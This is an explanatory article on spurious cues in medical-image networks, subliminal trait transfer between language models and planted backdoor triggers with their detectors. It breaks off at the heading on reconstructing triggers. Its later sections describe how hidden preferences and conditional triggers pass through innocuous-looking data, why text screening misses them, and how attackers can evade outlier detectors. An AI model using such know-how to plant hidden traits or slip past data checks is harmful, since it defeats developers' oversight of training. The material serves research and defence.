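Medical images, like photographs, carry traces of the equipment and file processing used to produce them. These traces differ between hospitals, and so do the patients. If one hospital's patients are much sicker than another's, a network can predict disease partly by recognising the hospital, even though nobody has altered an image.

### Pneumonia and the hospital

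In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of images labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which staff use for inpatients too ill to go to the radiology department. The labels also differed, because Mount Sinai images counted as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

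The researchers trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. They measured performance by the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image with the disease than to a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the AUC on images held out from training.

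| Trained on | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals had by far the highest pooled score, but within either hospital it did about as well as the network trained there alone. Its advantage comes from comparing images from different hospitals. About 92% of the pooled test images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, but only about 20% of those without it did. If we pair each image with pneumonia with each image without it, in about 74% of the pairs the image with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH. A network can rank those 74% correctly just by recognising the hospital.

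Suppose it scores every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, and ranks images from the same hospital as well as the table shows. Its pooled AUC would then be

0.74 × 1 + 0.18 × 0.805 + 0.06 × 0.733 + 0.02 × 0 ≈ 0.93

The second and third terms are for pairs from the same hospital, and the last is for pairs in which only the NIH patient has pneumonia. The result agrees with the measured 0.931, although other ways of scoring the images could give the same total. Zech and colleagues also ranked the images by hospital alone and got 0.861.

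The pooled score had therefore exaggerated how well the network found pneumonia, which explains the fall to 0.815 in Indiana. Recognising the hospital doesn't help to rank images that all come from one source, so the fairer comparison is with the scores within Mount Sinai and within NIH. The Indiana score is slightly higher than both, so the network was no worse at finding pneumonia there. That score is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.745 to 0.885, because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia.

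The researchers trained another network to identify the hospital an X-ray came from. It was right on more than 99.9% of images from NIH and Mount Sinai and 95.6% of those from Indiana. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. But the token was not necessary. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% probability. They suggest that differences in scanning, processing or compression may explain this.

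A network can be trained to identify hospitals, but this doesn't prove that a pneumonia network does so. To test this, Zech and colleagues varied how strongly hospital and disease were linked. They drew groups of 10,000 patients from each hospital and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. With equal rates at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on pooled test images and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it rose to 0.899 on pooled images but was 0.641 in Indiana. Reversing the rates gave 0.849 on pooled images and 0.683 in Indiana. The gains on pooled images clearly did not carry over to Indiana. The lower Indiana scores may also mean that using the hospital made the networks worse at finding pneumonia, but their confidence intervals overlap too much to be sure.

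The problem can also occur within a single hospital. A network could tell Mount Sinai's portable X-rays of ward patients from those of emergency patients with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers found out why only when they looked through the images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's files had inverted brightness, so air appeared white.

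### Matching patients on scanner and care

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, examined 23,557 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai health system, about 3% of which showed a fracture. They also had five variables about each patient, such as age and whether the patient had recently fallen, and fourteen about the patient's care, such as the scanner model and whether the X-ray was a priority order. They predicted fracture and all nineteen variables better than chance from the images alone, with an AUC of 0.78 for fracture and 1.00 for the scanner model. The care variables predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89 without the image, and adding it did not improve this.

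These variables are confounders, meaning that they are associated with both the image and the diagnosis. To test their influence, Badgeley and colleagues matched each of the 207 test images showing a fracture with a fracture-free image whose patient and care data were as similar as possible. If both groups of images came from the same scanners equally often, for example, recognising the scanner would not help to tell the groups apart.

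The AUC was 0.77 with randomly selected comparison images. Matching on age and sex lowered it only to 0.76, and matching on all five patient variables lowered it to 0.67. When the researchers also matched on care, it fell to 0.52 (confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58), so the predictions were no better than guessing. They concluded that the network had not detected fractures directly.

The study's design made this outcome more likely. Badgeley and colleagues reduced the network's representation of each image to the ten components that varied most between images, then fitted a simple classifier to those ten numbers instead of retraining the whole network. The scanner model was the best predictor of eight of the ten components, so the reduction may have discarded much of the information about fractures before the classifier was trained. The training data also had only 572 images with a fracture,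 and the researchers had shrunk every image to 299 by 299 pixels.

They then ran the matching test on a network that Gale and colleagues had developed in Australia. Its AUC was 0.99 with both random and matched comparison images. It had been trained on twice as many images, 12% of which showed fractures, and its input was a high-resolution crop around the hip joint. The test was less strict because the Australian data had fewer variables to match on, but evidently a network need not rely on confounders. Cropping may have helped by removing markers near the edge of the image, though it would not remove a trace that covers the whole image.

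Matching can only balance variables the hospital recorded. It may also make fractures harder to identify, because patients who resemble fracture patients in symptoms and care may have other injuries that look similar on an X-ray. The fall from 0.77 to 0.52 could therefore include some loss of real diagnostic ability.

A network's score can mislead a doctor even when the network uses confounders accurately. A doctor who knows that a patient has fallen may count that evidence twice if the score already reflects it indirectly. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image score with the patient data as if they were independent, which gave an AUC of 0.84. A model trained on both together, which could allow for the overlap, reached 0.86.

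### Beans, beer and knee X-rays

A later study trained networks to make predictions with no medical basis. According to Dartmouth Health, the American hospital group whose researchers led the study, the networks learned to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* gives AUCs of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer, both modest but well above guessing.

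The researchers traced the signal to other properties that a network could read from the same images. These included the patient's sex and race, the clinical centre and the scanner's manufacturer, ZME Science reports. In a related conference paper, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) predicted the clinical centre with more than 95% accuracy. Diets differ between regions and between groups of people, so any of these properties could help to predict who drinks beer. The team tried to remove such influences, but Healthcare in Europe describes the attempts as only marginally successful, because the networks learned other patterns instead.

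Some of the signal may come from anatomy rather than equipment. Men's and women's knees differ in size and shape, so if more women than men avoid beer, a network can use that difference to make the prediction. A network's ability to identify the clinical centre from an image also doesn't show how much its beer prediction depends on the centre. Matching drinkers and abstainers on centre and sex, as in the fracture study, would give a better estimate.

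Heat maps did not expose the problem. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026) cites the bean prediction as an example of moderate accuracy with spurious heat maps.

### COVID-19 and the source of the images

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams trained networks to detect the disease on chest X-rays, using positive images from one source and negative images from another. Any consistent difference between the sources was therefore perfectly correlated with the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee recreated this situation in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), with 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative images from NIH.

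The networks did very well on held-out images from these sources but lost about half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did poorly on the first collection. In the Spanish data, the negative images came from a single hospital and the positive ones from several, over different periods, although the data had seemed safer because all of it came from one region.

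DeGrave and colleagues considered other explanations for the gap. Simpler networks had the same problem, so network size did not explain it. The gap also remained when the researchers counted only images in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They checked this because some Spanish patients had tested positive without visible signs on their X-rays, which could have made the new task harder.

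The researchers first made heat maps to find out which cues the networks used. These often highlighted the left-right markers, the image edges and the shoulders. They then edited images to test whether such features affected the predictions. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image divided the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about 280 for the positive image and multiplied them by about a million for the negative one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. No random patch lowered the positive image's odds as much, and only four raised the negative image's odds more. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to its top corners, where they usually were in positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700. The edits are better evidence than the heat maps because they measure a cue's effect directly, but large effects on a few images don't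 show how much of the overall accuracy depends on that cue.

The researchers conclude that signs of disease account for less than half of the networks' performance. They reason that half of it disappears on new data, and that part of the rest may come from cues found in both collections, such as the position of the shoulders, which differed between positive and negative images. Their conclusion is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the remaining performance came from shared cues.

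### Predicting race from medical images

Networks can read some information about patients from images taken at almost any hospital. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which radiologists generally believe is almost impossible to tell from an image. Standard networks, each trained on one of three large collections of chest X-rays, identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99 on that collection and 0.96 to 0.98 on the other two. Networks could also predict race with an AUC of up to 0.96 from chest CT scans and up to 0.81 from mammograms.

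The obvious explanations accounted for little of this. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and disease labels with at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached only 0.65. However, after training on data with an equal distribution of diseases, the network's AUC was 0.75, far below the usual figure. This could mean that the network had been using disease, but balancing the data may also have left fewer images for training.

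Gichoya and colleagues then filtered the images. A low-pass filter keeps broad shapes and removes fine detail, while a high-pass filter does the opposite. Networks trained on high-pass images could still predict race when the images had no recognisable structures and the team's radiologists could not tell they were X-rays. Low-pass filtering substantially reduced performance only when it badly degraded the images. Networks predicted race better than chance even from images of 4 by 4 pixels, and they usually did almost as well with one ninth of an image as with all of it. The researchers could not trace the signal to any region or level of detail.

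These experiments show that medical images contain information about race, but not that diagnostic networks use it. Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks to predict race, whereas a diagnostic network learns from disease labels and might ignore race. Race becomes a spurious cue in diagnosis only if it correlates with the diagnostic labels in the training data and the network learns that correlation.

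The researchers acknowledge that they did not establish any new disparities. They cite earlier work in which chest X-ray networks were more likely to wrongly classify Black and female patients as healthy, and infer from the two findings that networks "appear to make use of this capability to produce different health outcomes". The evidence doesn't establish this, because error rates could also differ if the labels are less accurate for some groups or if some groups have their X-rays at a different stage of disease. A more direct test would be to train diagnostic networks on data in which race and disease are linked to different degrees, as in the pneumonia experiment, and compare their errors.

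The results are stronger evidence against the proposal to remove information about race from the images before training, because researchers cannot selectively remove a signal they cannot locate. Gichoya and colleagues recommend measuring a network's performance separately for each racial group, which can reveal a disparity whatever its cause.

Race may be harder to predict from images other than X-rays. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) tested networks on ultrasound videos of the heart. The networks predicted age and sex accurately at different institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and did not generalize well. The study attributes the race predictions to confounders that commonly differ between racial groups. This does not refute the X-ray results, since the two kinds of image contain different information.

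### Testing at new hospitals

Zech and colleagues recommend testing networks on images from a varied group of outside hospitals. The main advantage is that testers don't need to know the cue in advance. If a network relies on a link between scanner and disease that exists at only one hospital, it should perform worse elsewhere.

The tests should score each hospital separately. The network in Zech and colleagues' study had an AUC of 0.815 on the Indiana images. When they pooled those images with images from the two training hospitals, the AUC was 0.934, slightly higher than for the training hospitals alone. The pooled score hid the weaker result in Indiana because the network could still use differences between hospitals to raise its score. Even the network trained only on Mount Sinai images scored higher on those two hospitals pooled than on either one alone.

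A network may score lower at a new hospital for reasons other than a spurious cue, such as different patients or labelling rules. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports that a COVID-19 network's AUC differed even between two sets of patients from the same institution, at 0.76 on one and 0.67 on the other.

A more serious limitation is that some cues occur at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs also show a tube. A network that detects tubes may score well wherever it is tested, yet miss the untreated emergency patients who most need a diagnosis. Portable scanners could be a similar cue for pneumonia, since hospitals use them for their sickest patients. DeGrave and colleagues also found that networks could predict a patient's sex and the direction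 of the X-ray beam at new hospitals, so a network could use either to make a diagnosis there without detecting any sign of disease.

A tester can expose a shared cue by using patients in whom the cue and the disease do not occur together, such as people with a collapsed lung and no tube. Matching or editing the images can also work. But someone has to suspect the cue before running these tests, and several recent tools are meant to help with that step. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) describes software that checks large collections before training and suggests images for people to review. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit that searches for such cues in the representations of medical images.

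*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used networks to detect particular cues. If a detector for image sharpness can separate COVID-19 images from the rest, sharpness is linked to the diagnosis in that collection. The detectors found such links for sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain cues that nobody had built a detector for.

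## Hidden signals in text written by another model

Lists of numbers written by a language model can contain a signal that another model may pick up when trained on them. This signal is much harder to describe than sharpness or contrast, which engineers can build a detector for because they know what to look for.

A language model is a network that takes text as a series of tokens (words, parts of words or digits) and gives each possible next token a probability. It generates text by drawing one token at a time from these probabilities. Developers often use distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a student can acquire a preference for owls from training on a teacher's number sequences.

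### From an instruction about owls to a list of numbers

The original code is public, and van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, reran it on models that anyone can download. The experiment has five steps:

1. The researchers give a model a system prompt, a standing instruction that it reads before every request. It begins, for example, "You love owls. You think about owls all the time." This model is the teacher.
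2. The teacher continues 30,000 short number sequences, adding up to ten numbers between 0 and 999 to each.
3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. The researchers keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on these answers, which means training it further from its existing weights. This student never receives the instruction about owls.
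5. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

Fine-tuning on any list of numbers might change a model's answers, so a control student is also trained on numbers that the same model generated without the instruction.

The largest reported effect was for politicians. A student based on Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion weights, named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. Among animals, eagle, panda and phoenix showed clear effects, but students trained on the elephant, dog or tiger numbers named those animals less often than the control did. Gemma, a smaller model, showed weaker effects than Qwen, and Ministral showed almost none. When the teachers continued chess openings instead of number sequences, the preferences still passed to the students, though less strongly.

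Besides changing Qwen's preference, training on an animal's numbers reduced how often it gave a valid answer to the animal question, from 99% of the time to about half.

### Looking for the signal in the numbers

Van der Weijden and colleagues compared the numbers from a teacher instructed to love pandas with those from the control. Certain numbers, mostly ones with consecutive digits such as 123, appeared unusually often in both sets, to nearly the same degree. A linear classifier trained to tell the two kinds of sequence apart had an AUC of 0.53, where guessing gives 0.5. The researchers concluded that no specific number produces the preference for pandas.

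The classifier result doesn't rule out a difference in number frequencies. If the classifier's scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.53 means that the two averages are about 0.1 standard deviations apart. Averaging the scores of 10,000 sequences would make the standard deviation a hundred times smaller, so the same gap would be about ten standard deviations. This is the square-root rule that also makes a faint noise pattern detectable across many pixels. So unless the 0.53 is due to chance, an inspector who had examples from both teachers to train the classifier could recognise the whole training set, even without being able to reliably classify a single sequence.

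Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much of the effect number frequencies alone could produce. They counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's answers. They then took sequences from the unmodified model and replaced every number with a random draw from those frequencies, so the order of the numbers carried no information. In three versions of Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million weights, these sequences produced 40% to 92% of the original effect. In four versions of a larger model, OLMo-1B, they produced only 5% to 36%. Cloud and colleagues had earlier shuffled the numbers across a teacher's answers in GPT-4.1 nano, which keeps the frequencies but destroys the order, and much less of the preference passed on. Evidently the signal is partly in the frequencies and partly in the order, in proportions that depend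 on the model.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that Schrodi and colleagues traced the hidden signal to a small number of "divergence tokens", positions where teachers with different preferences would choose different next tokens. Finding these positions requires running the candidate teachers, so the method is of little use to someone who has only the text.

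### Why imitation can pass on an unrelated trait

Cloud and colleagues also gave a theoretical explanation. As Tang and colleagues summarise it, if teacher and student start from the same weights, then under suitable conditions training the student on the teacher's outputs moves its weights in a direction aligned with the change in the teacher's weights. A short calculation for squared error shows why.

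Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and f(x; θ) the outputs for an input x. The teacher takes a small training step d, so its weights become θ₀ + d. The student starts at θ₀ and learns to match the teacher's outputs by minimising

½ × average of ‖f(x; θ) − f(x; θ₀ + d)‖²

For a small step, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about J(x)d, where the matrix J(x) lists how much each output changes with each weight. With a learning rate of η, the student's first gradient step is then

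s ≈ η × average of J(x)ᵀJ(x)d

To see whether the two steps point in similar directions, we multiply them together:

d · s ≈ η × average of ‖J(x)d‖² ≥ 0

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are. If the teacher took a gradient step that lowered its loss on some task, the student's step also lowers the student's loss on that task or leaves it unchanged. The loss stays unchanged only if the teacher's step did not change the teacher's outputs for the chosen inputs.

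The calculation covers one small step of ordinary gradient descent and doesn't predict the size of the effect. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed. A teacher given only a system prompt still has its original weights, so the argument doesn't apply directly to the owl experiment described above, although Cloud and colleagues also used fine-tuned teachers.

### Learning digits from noise

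A demonstration with the MNIST handwritten digits comes closer to these conditions. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) describes a version in which the network has two hidden layers and 13 outputs, ten for the digits and three with no meaning. The teacher learns to classify digits, and its training loss ignores the three meaningless outputs. The student starts from the same initial weights as the teacher and learns to match only those three outputs of the teacher on 60,000 images of random noise.

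The student is trained without digits, labels or the teacher's ten digit outputs, yet it classifies real digits far better than chance, as *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) explains. In the original demonstration by Cloud and colleagues, the student's accuracy was over 50%, compared with 10% for guessing.

This is possible because all 13 outputs depend on the same hidden layers. Training the teacher on digits changes those layers, which also changes the three extra outputs. To match those outputs, the student has to change its own hidden layers, and because it started from the same weights as the teacher, its layers tend to change in a similar way. The weights leading to the student's digit outputs stay at their random starting values, but the teacher's hidden layers were trained with digit weights that started at those same values.

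### How much the starting weights matter

The faint image signals that Ilyas and colleagues studied could teach a new network that started from different random weights. The theory of subliminal learning does not guarantee transfer between models with different starting weights, because the student's J(x) would differ from the teacher's and the product could be negative. Cloud and colleagues found that the preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

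Tang and colleagues nevertheless found some transfer between different models. They trained many students with different settings and measured the share that gave the target animal a higher probability than every control student did. The table shows this share and the median gain among those students, in percentage points.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
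|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Every share is well above chance, so the effect does not require a shared starting point. But sharing one makes the effect far stronger, at least in small models trained on number sequences.

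Blank and colleagues offer an explanation that also covers teachers with a system prompt. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour in a particular direction when added to its internal signals. They found that the owl-type instruction acts much like such a vector and that the student learns a similar one. Removing the vector while the teacher wrote its numbers prevented nearly all the transfer. Undoing the shift along the student's own learned vector removed more than half of the preference it had acquired. The vector also gave some indication of which preferences would transfer. For four of sixteen animals, adding it to Qwen did not make the model name the animal, and students did not acquire those preferences either.

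### No mark on the test input

In the image experiments, a cue in the input changed the network's answer, so researchers could test for it by adding it to other images. Subliminal learning instead changes the student's general behaviour. A question about favourite animals contains none of the numbers the student was trained on, so researchers have no cue to add or remove.

The change can still be quite specific. In Tang and colleagues' tests on four Pythia models, training raised the probability of the teacher's animal by 0.29 to 0.47 after openings such as "My favorite animal is the". After unrelated openings, such as sums, it rose by only 0.018 on average. The combined probability of nine other animals fell slightly.

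Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, showed that a conditional behaviour can also pass from a teacher model to a student through unrelated data. They trained the teacher to answer in French whenever a request contained a woman's name, then trained the student on number sequences the teacher generated, which contained no names and no French. The student answered in French to 23.5% of requests with a woman's name and to none with a man's name. The trained student responds to a cue, much as a model with a planted trigger does, but the cue never appeared in its training data.

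A teacher model can pass on skills too. Dubiński and colleagues trained one to count letters, then trained a student on its answers to 11,000 ordinary requests. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, while a control trained on the original model's answers stayed at 26.6%. When they restricted training to certain parts of the network, the student reached 59.8%. The student learned a harder skill, predicting the outputs of a small random network, only when it was also trained on the teacher's probabilities for the most likely tokens. Training on the text alone taught it only the answer format.

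### The LoRA objection

Most of these experiments fine-tune the student with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Instead of changing a large weight matrix W₀ directly, LoRA leaves it fixed and learns two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is added to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r) × BA

The rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and α scales the change. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, full fine-tuning changes all 16.8 million original weights, while LoRA at rank 8 trains only 65,536 numbers.

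Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that subliminal learning usually rose and then fell as they increased the LoRA rank. Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers from a teacher model that preferred wolves, it mentioned them in 1.0% of answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. The effect peaked at rank 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and the preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. They concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of LoRA settings and the prompts used in training.

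Blank and colleagues also found no subliminal transfer under full fine-tuning. But failure at some settings doesn't prove that LoRA is necessary, because full fine-tuning may need a different learning rate or more data. Tang and colleagues tested this with teachers for dogs and lions in Pythia-160M. They trained students with and without LoRA, using either plain gradient descent or AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight. They tried a range of learning rates for each combination. Full fine-tuning with AdamW failed at all eight learning rates. Full fine-tuning with plain gradient descent worked, but more weakly than LoRA, especially for lions.

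The students that acquired a preference also became worse at predicting ordinary text, with loss rising by roughly 1 to 4 units per token. An increase of 1 reduces the typical probability the model gives the correct next token to about a third of its former value, and an increase of 4 reduces it to about a fiftieth. A developer would probably reject such a model. Tang and colleagues also cite work in which full fine-tuning on 10,000 examples failed at every learning rate tried, but succeeded with far more data.

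The title of Nief and colleagues' paper is therefore too strong. The digit demonstration doesn't use LoRA, and language models can acquire a preference without it. But LoRA makes the effect much easier to obtain from about 10,000 examples. The effect is still a practical concern because LoRA is common in commercial fine-tuning services. The strongest early results came from OpenAI's service, which doesn't disclose its training method.

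A student model's preference can depend on the system prompt used in testing. The student trained with Qwen's default system prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the same prompt, but in 12.9% when tested with an empty one. For cats and eagles, the researchers could restore most of the effect by applying the LoRA matrices only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt. That word works rather like a cue that is present in every conversation under the default settings. A developer who tests the model with a different prompt could miss the preference.

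### When a related trait gains more

An October 2026 study, Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, asked whether students acquire exactly the teacher's preference or a related one. They used sets of 30 colours, animals or cities, trained a student for each teacher preference, and measured the change in every possible answer. For a teacher that prefers z and a student's answer z′, the gain is

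gain(z, z′) = average over questions of log [ p_after(z′) / p_before(z′) ]

where p_before and p_after are the student's probabilities for the answer before and after training. A gain of zero means no change, and a gain of 0.69 means that the probability has doubled.

Preferences often spread to similar answers. A teacher instructed to love emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". Across 30 combinations of model, data and training method, with 30 teachers in each, the answer whose probability rose most was not the teacher's preferred one in 678 of 900 cases.

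The numbers written by a vermilion teacher had an even more lopsided effect. After 50 training steps, red, crimson, scarlet and vermilion had gained similar amounts relative to a control student. By the end of training, the gain was 10.89 for red, 6.21 for scarlet and only 0.16 for vermilion. The typical probability of "vermilion" had risen by about a sixth, while that of "red" was about 54,000 times higher than in the control. This ratio is so large partly because "red" had a very low starting probability, since the untrained model answered "blue" most of the time. When Zhao and Zhong compared final probabilities instead of gains, other answers were still often more probable than the teacher's own.

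This may help explain some of the apparent failures in the reproduction by van der Weijden and colleagues. A student that names elephants less often after training on numbers from a teacher that prefers elephants might have acquired a preference for a related animal. Zhao and Zhong used LoRA at rank 8 and always started teacher and student from the same model, so it is unclear whether this also happens with full fine-tuning or between different models.

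### Checking training data by its meaning

Developers commonly screen training text for unwanted content with word lists or with another language model that reads each example. These screens can remove an explicit statement that owls are wonderful. The filtered sequences contain no such statement, and a stricter check of their meaning would find nothing more to remove.

Even a thorough screen of the text can miss the signal if the student also learns from the teacher's probabilities. Tang and colleagues had students write continuations of ordinary documents and then learn from the probabilities that a teacher biased toward a target animal gave to each possible next token. They discarded any continuation that mentioned an animal. A second language model judged that 0.29% of the remaining texts referred to the target animal, compared with 0.09% for controls, yet the students still acquired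 the preference. The teacher can give the word "bear" a raised probability even if the text never uses it. When the researchers excluded 43 animal-name tokens from the comparison of the teacher's and student's most likely tokens, the effect fell sharply but did not disappear.

Using data from a different base model should reduce the risk, because traits transfer more weakly between different models, but a developer would need to know which model wrote the text. Changes to training may also help. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a method that reduces the unwanted preference while preserving much of what the student should learn. According to a forum post, *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices*, another method works only if the developer already knows the trait. The post adds that nobody can yet reliably predict which traits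 a training run will pass on, although steering vectors give partial predictions for simple preferences.

Examining the trained student can reveal a hidden signal that cannot be found in its training text. Nief and colleagues found that a single direction in the LoRA matrices could reproduce most of the effect at ranks below 64, so the fine-tuning weights are worth inspecting. Testing the student's behaviour can also help, but it requires a control student trained on comparable data, the system prompts that users will have, and questions that cover more than the suspected trait. For example, testing the vermilion student only for a preference for vermilion would have shown almost no change.

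## Deliberately planted triggers and the search for them

A backdoor is a spurious association that someone plants on purpose, by changing the training data, the training procedure or the finished weights. Its cue, called the trigger, makes the network give an output the attacker chose, while other inputs get their usual answers. Researchers who plant backdoors themselves know which networks have one, so they can count a detector's misses and false alarms. In most of the cases so far, researchers could not tell how many cues a test had missed, because they had no complete list of those a network had learned.

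A trigger for an image network can be a small patch, a faint pattern over the whole picture, a visual style or an ordinary object. For a language model, it can be a word, a phrase, a grammatical pattern or a style of writing. In a dirty-label attack, the training examples that contain the trigger have wrong labels, which a careful reviewer might notice. They all have correct labels in a clean-label attack, as in the experiments of Yang and colleagues.

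A network's accuracy on ordinary test images is a poor guide to whether it has learned a planted trigger. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) planted triggers in CIFAR-10 in eight set-ups. The networks' accuracy on images without the trigger was between 86% and 87% in all eight, but their accuracy on images with the trigger ranged from 76% down to 11%. A network that assigned every image to the same one of the ten classes would score about 10%.

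### Can people see the trigger?

Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, tested whether people could spot a trigger designed to be invisible. They told 20 participants what backdoor triggers typically look like, then asked them to pick out the one marked image from groups that also contained four clean ones. They prepared 200 such groups for each of three datasets.

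Participants chose the wrong image 80.78% of the time for small CIFAR-10 photographs, 80.43% for larger ImageNet photographs and 79.45% for photographs of cars. Random guessing would be wrong 80% of the time. If every participant judged all 200 groups, each figure would have a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the results are consistent with guessing. Probably no participant could reliably spot the marked image either, since one person who always found it would have lowered the failure rate by four points.

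The researchers tested their own triggers, so the result doesn't show how visible other people's triggers are. Participants also compared five different pictures, which is harder than comparing a picture with its unmarked original. A trigger can also be hard to see without being very effective. The trigger sent 98% of CIFAR-10 test images to the target class, but only 40% of the car photographs.

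### Outliers among the representations

Even if people cannot see the marked images, a network trained on them may represent them differently from other images in their class. Tran, Li and Madry used this idea in 2018 for a detector called spectral signatures. It has five steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each class, collect the representations of all the training images with that label and subtract their average.
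3. Find the direction v in which these representations vary most.
4. Score each image by how far its representation r lies from the average r̄ along that direction, using (v · (r − r̄))².
5. Remove the images with the highest scores and train a new network on the rest.

A short calculation shows when this can work. Suppose a share ε of a class carries the trigger, and the trigger shifts their representations by a distance Δ. The variance in the direction of the shift then rises by

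ε(1 − ε) × Δ²

If Δ is ten times the natural standard deviation in that direction, marking 5% of the class raises the variance to almost six times its natural value, and the direction is likely to stand out. With the same Δ, marking five images in 5,000 raises the variance by only 10%, so the direction of greatest variance probably reflects something else, such as the animal's pose. It would therefore be hard to use this method to find the one to three marked images that were enough in the experiments with rare patterns.

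Two other detectors also look for unusual representations. Activation clustering divides each class into groups with similar representations and looks for a group that seems out of place. SPECTRE estimates the natural variation using a method that is robust to outliers, then rescales the representations to make a weak shift stand out more. Khaddaj and colleagues compared all three detectors. The table gives percentage accuracy on test images with the trigger, after each detector had removed the training images it flagged. Successful removal would bring accuracy back to about 86%.

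| Set-up | Labels of marked images | Training data marked | No removal | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | 1.5% | 19.9 | 19.7 | 31.0 | 20.2 |
| 2 | Wrong | 5% | 12.9 | 12.9 | 13.6 | – |
| 3 | Wrong | 1.5% | 49.6 | 48.9 | 78.2 | 45.3 |
| 4 | Wrong | 5% | 10.7 | 10.8 | 13.3 | – |
| 5 | Correct | 1.5% | 75.6 | 82.8 | 85.4 | 80.7 |
| 6 | Correct | 5% | 41.9 | 51.1 | 85.6 | 51.2 |
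| 7 | Correct | 5% | 71.7 | 73.3 | 82.7 | 77.0 |
| 8 | Correct | 10% | 52.1 | 56.8 | 71.9 | 52.3 |

Spectral signatures worked well in most of the clean-label set-ups but failed in three of the four set-ups with wrong labels. Khaddaj and colleagues wrote their own version of the method, so the original might do better. All three detectors rely on marked and clean images forming separate groups in the representations, and an attacker who knows this can design a trigger that avoids this separation. They also need the training data, which someone who downloads a finished network usually doesn't have.

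### Reconstructing the trigger

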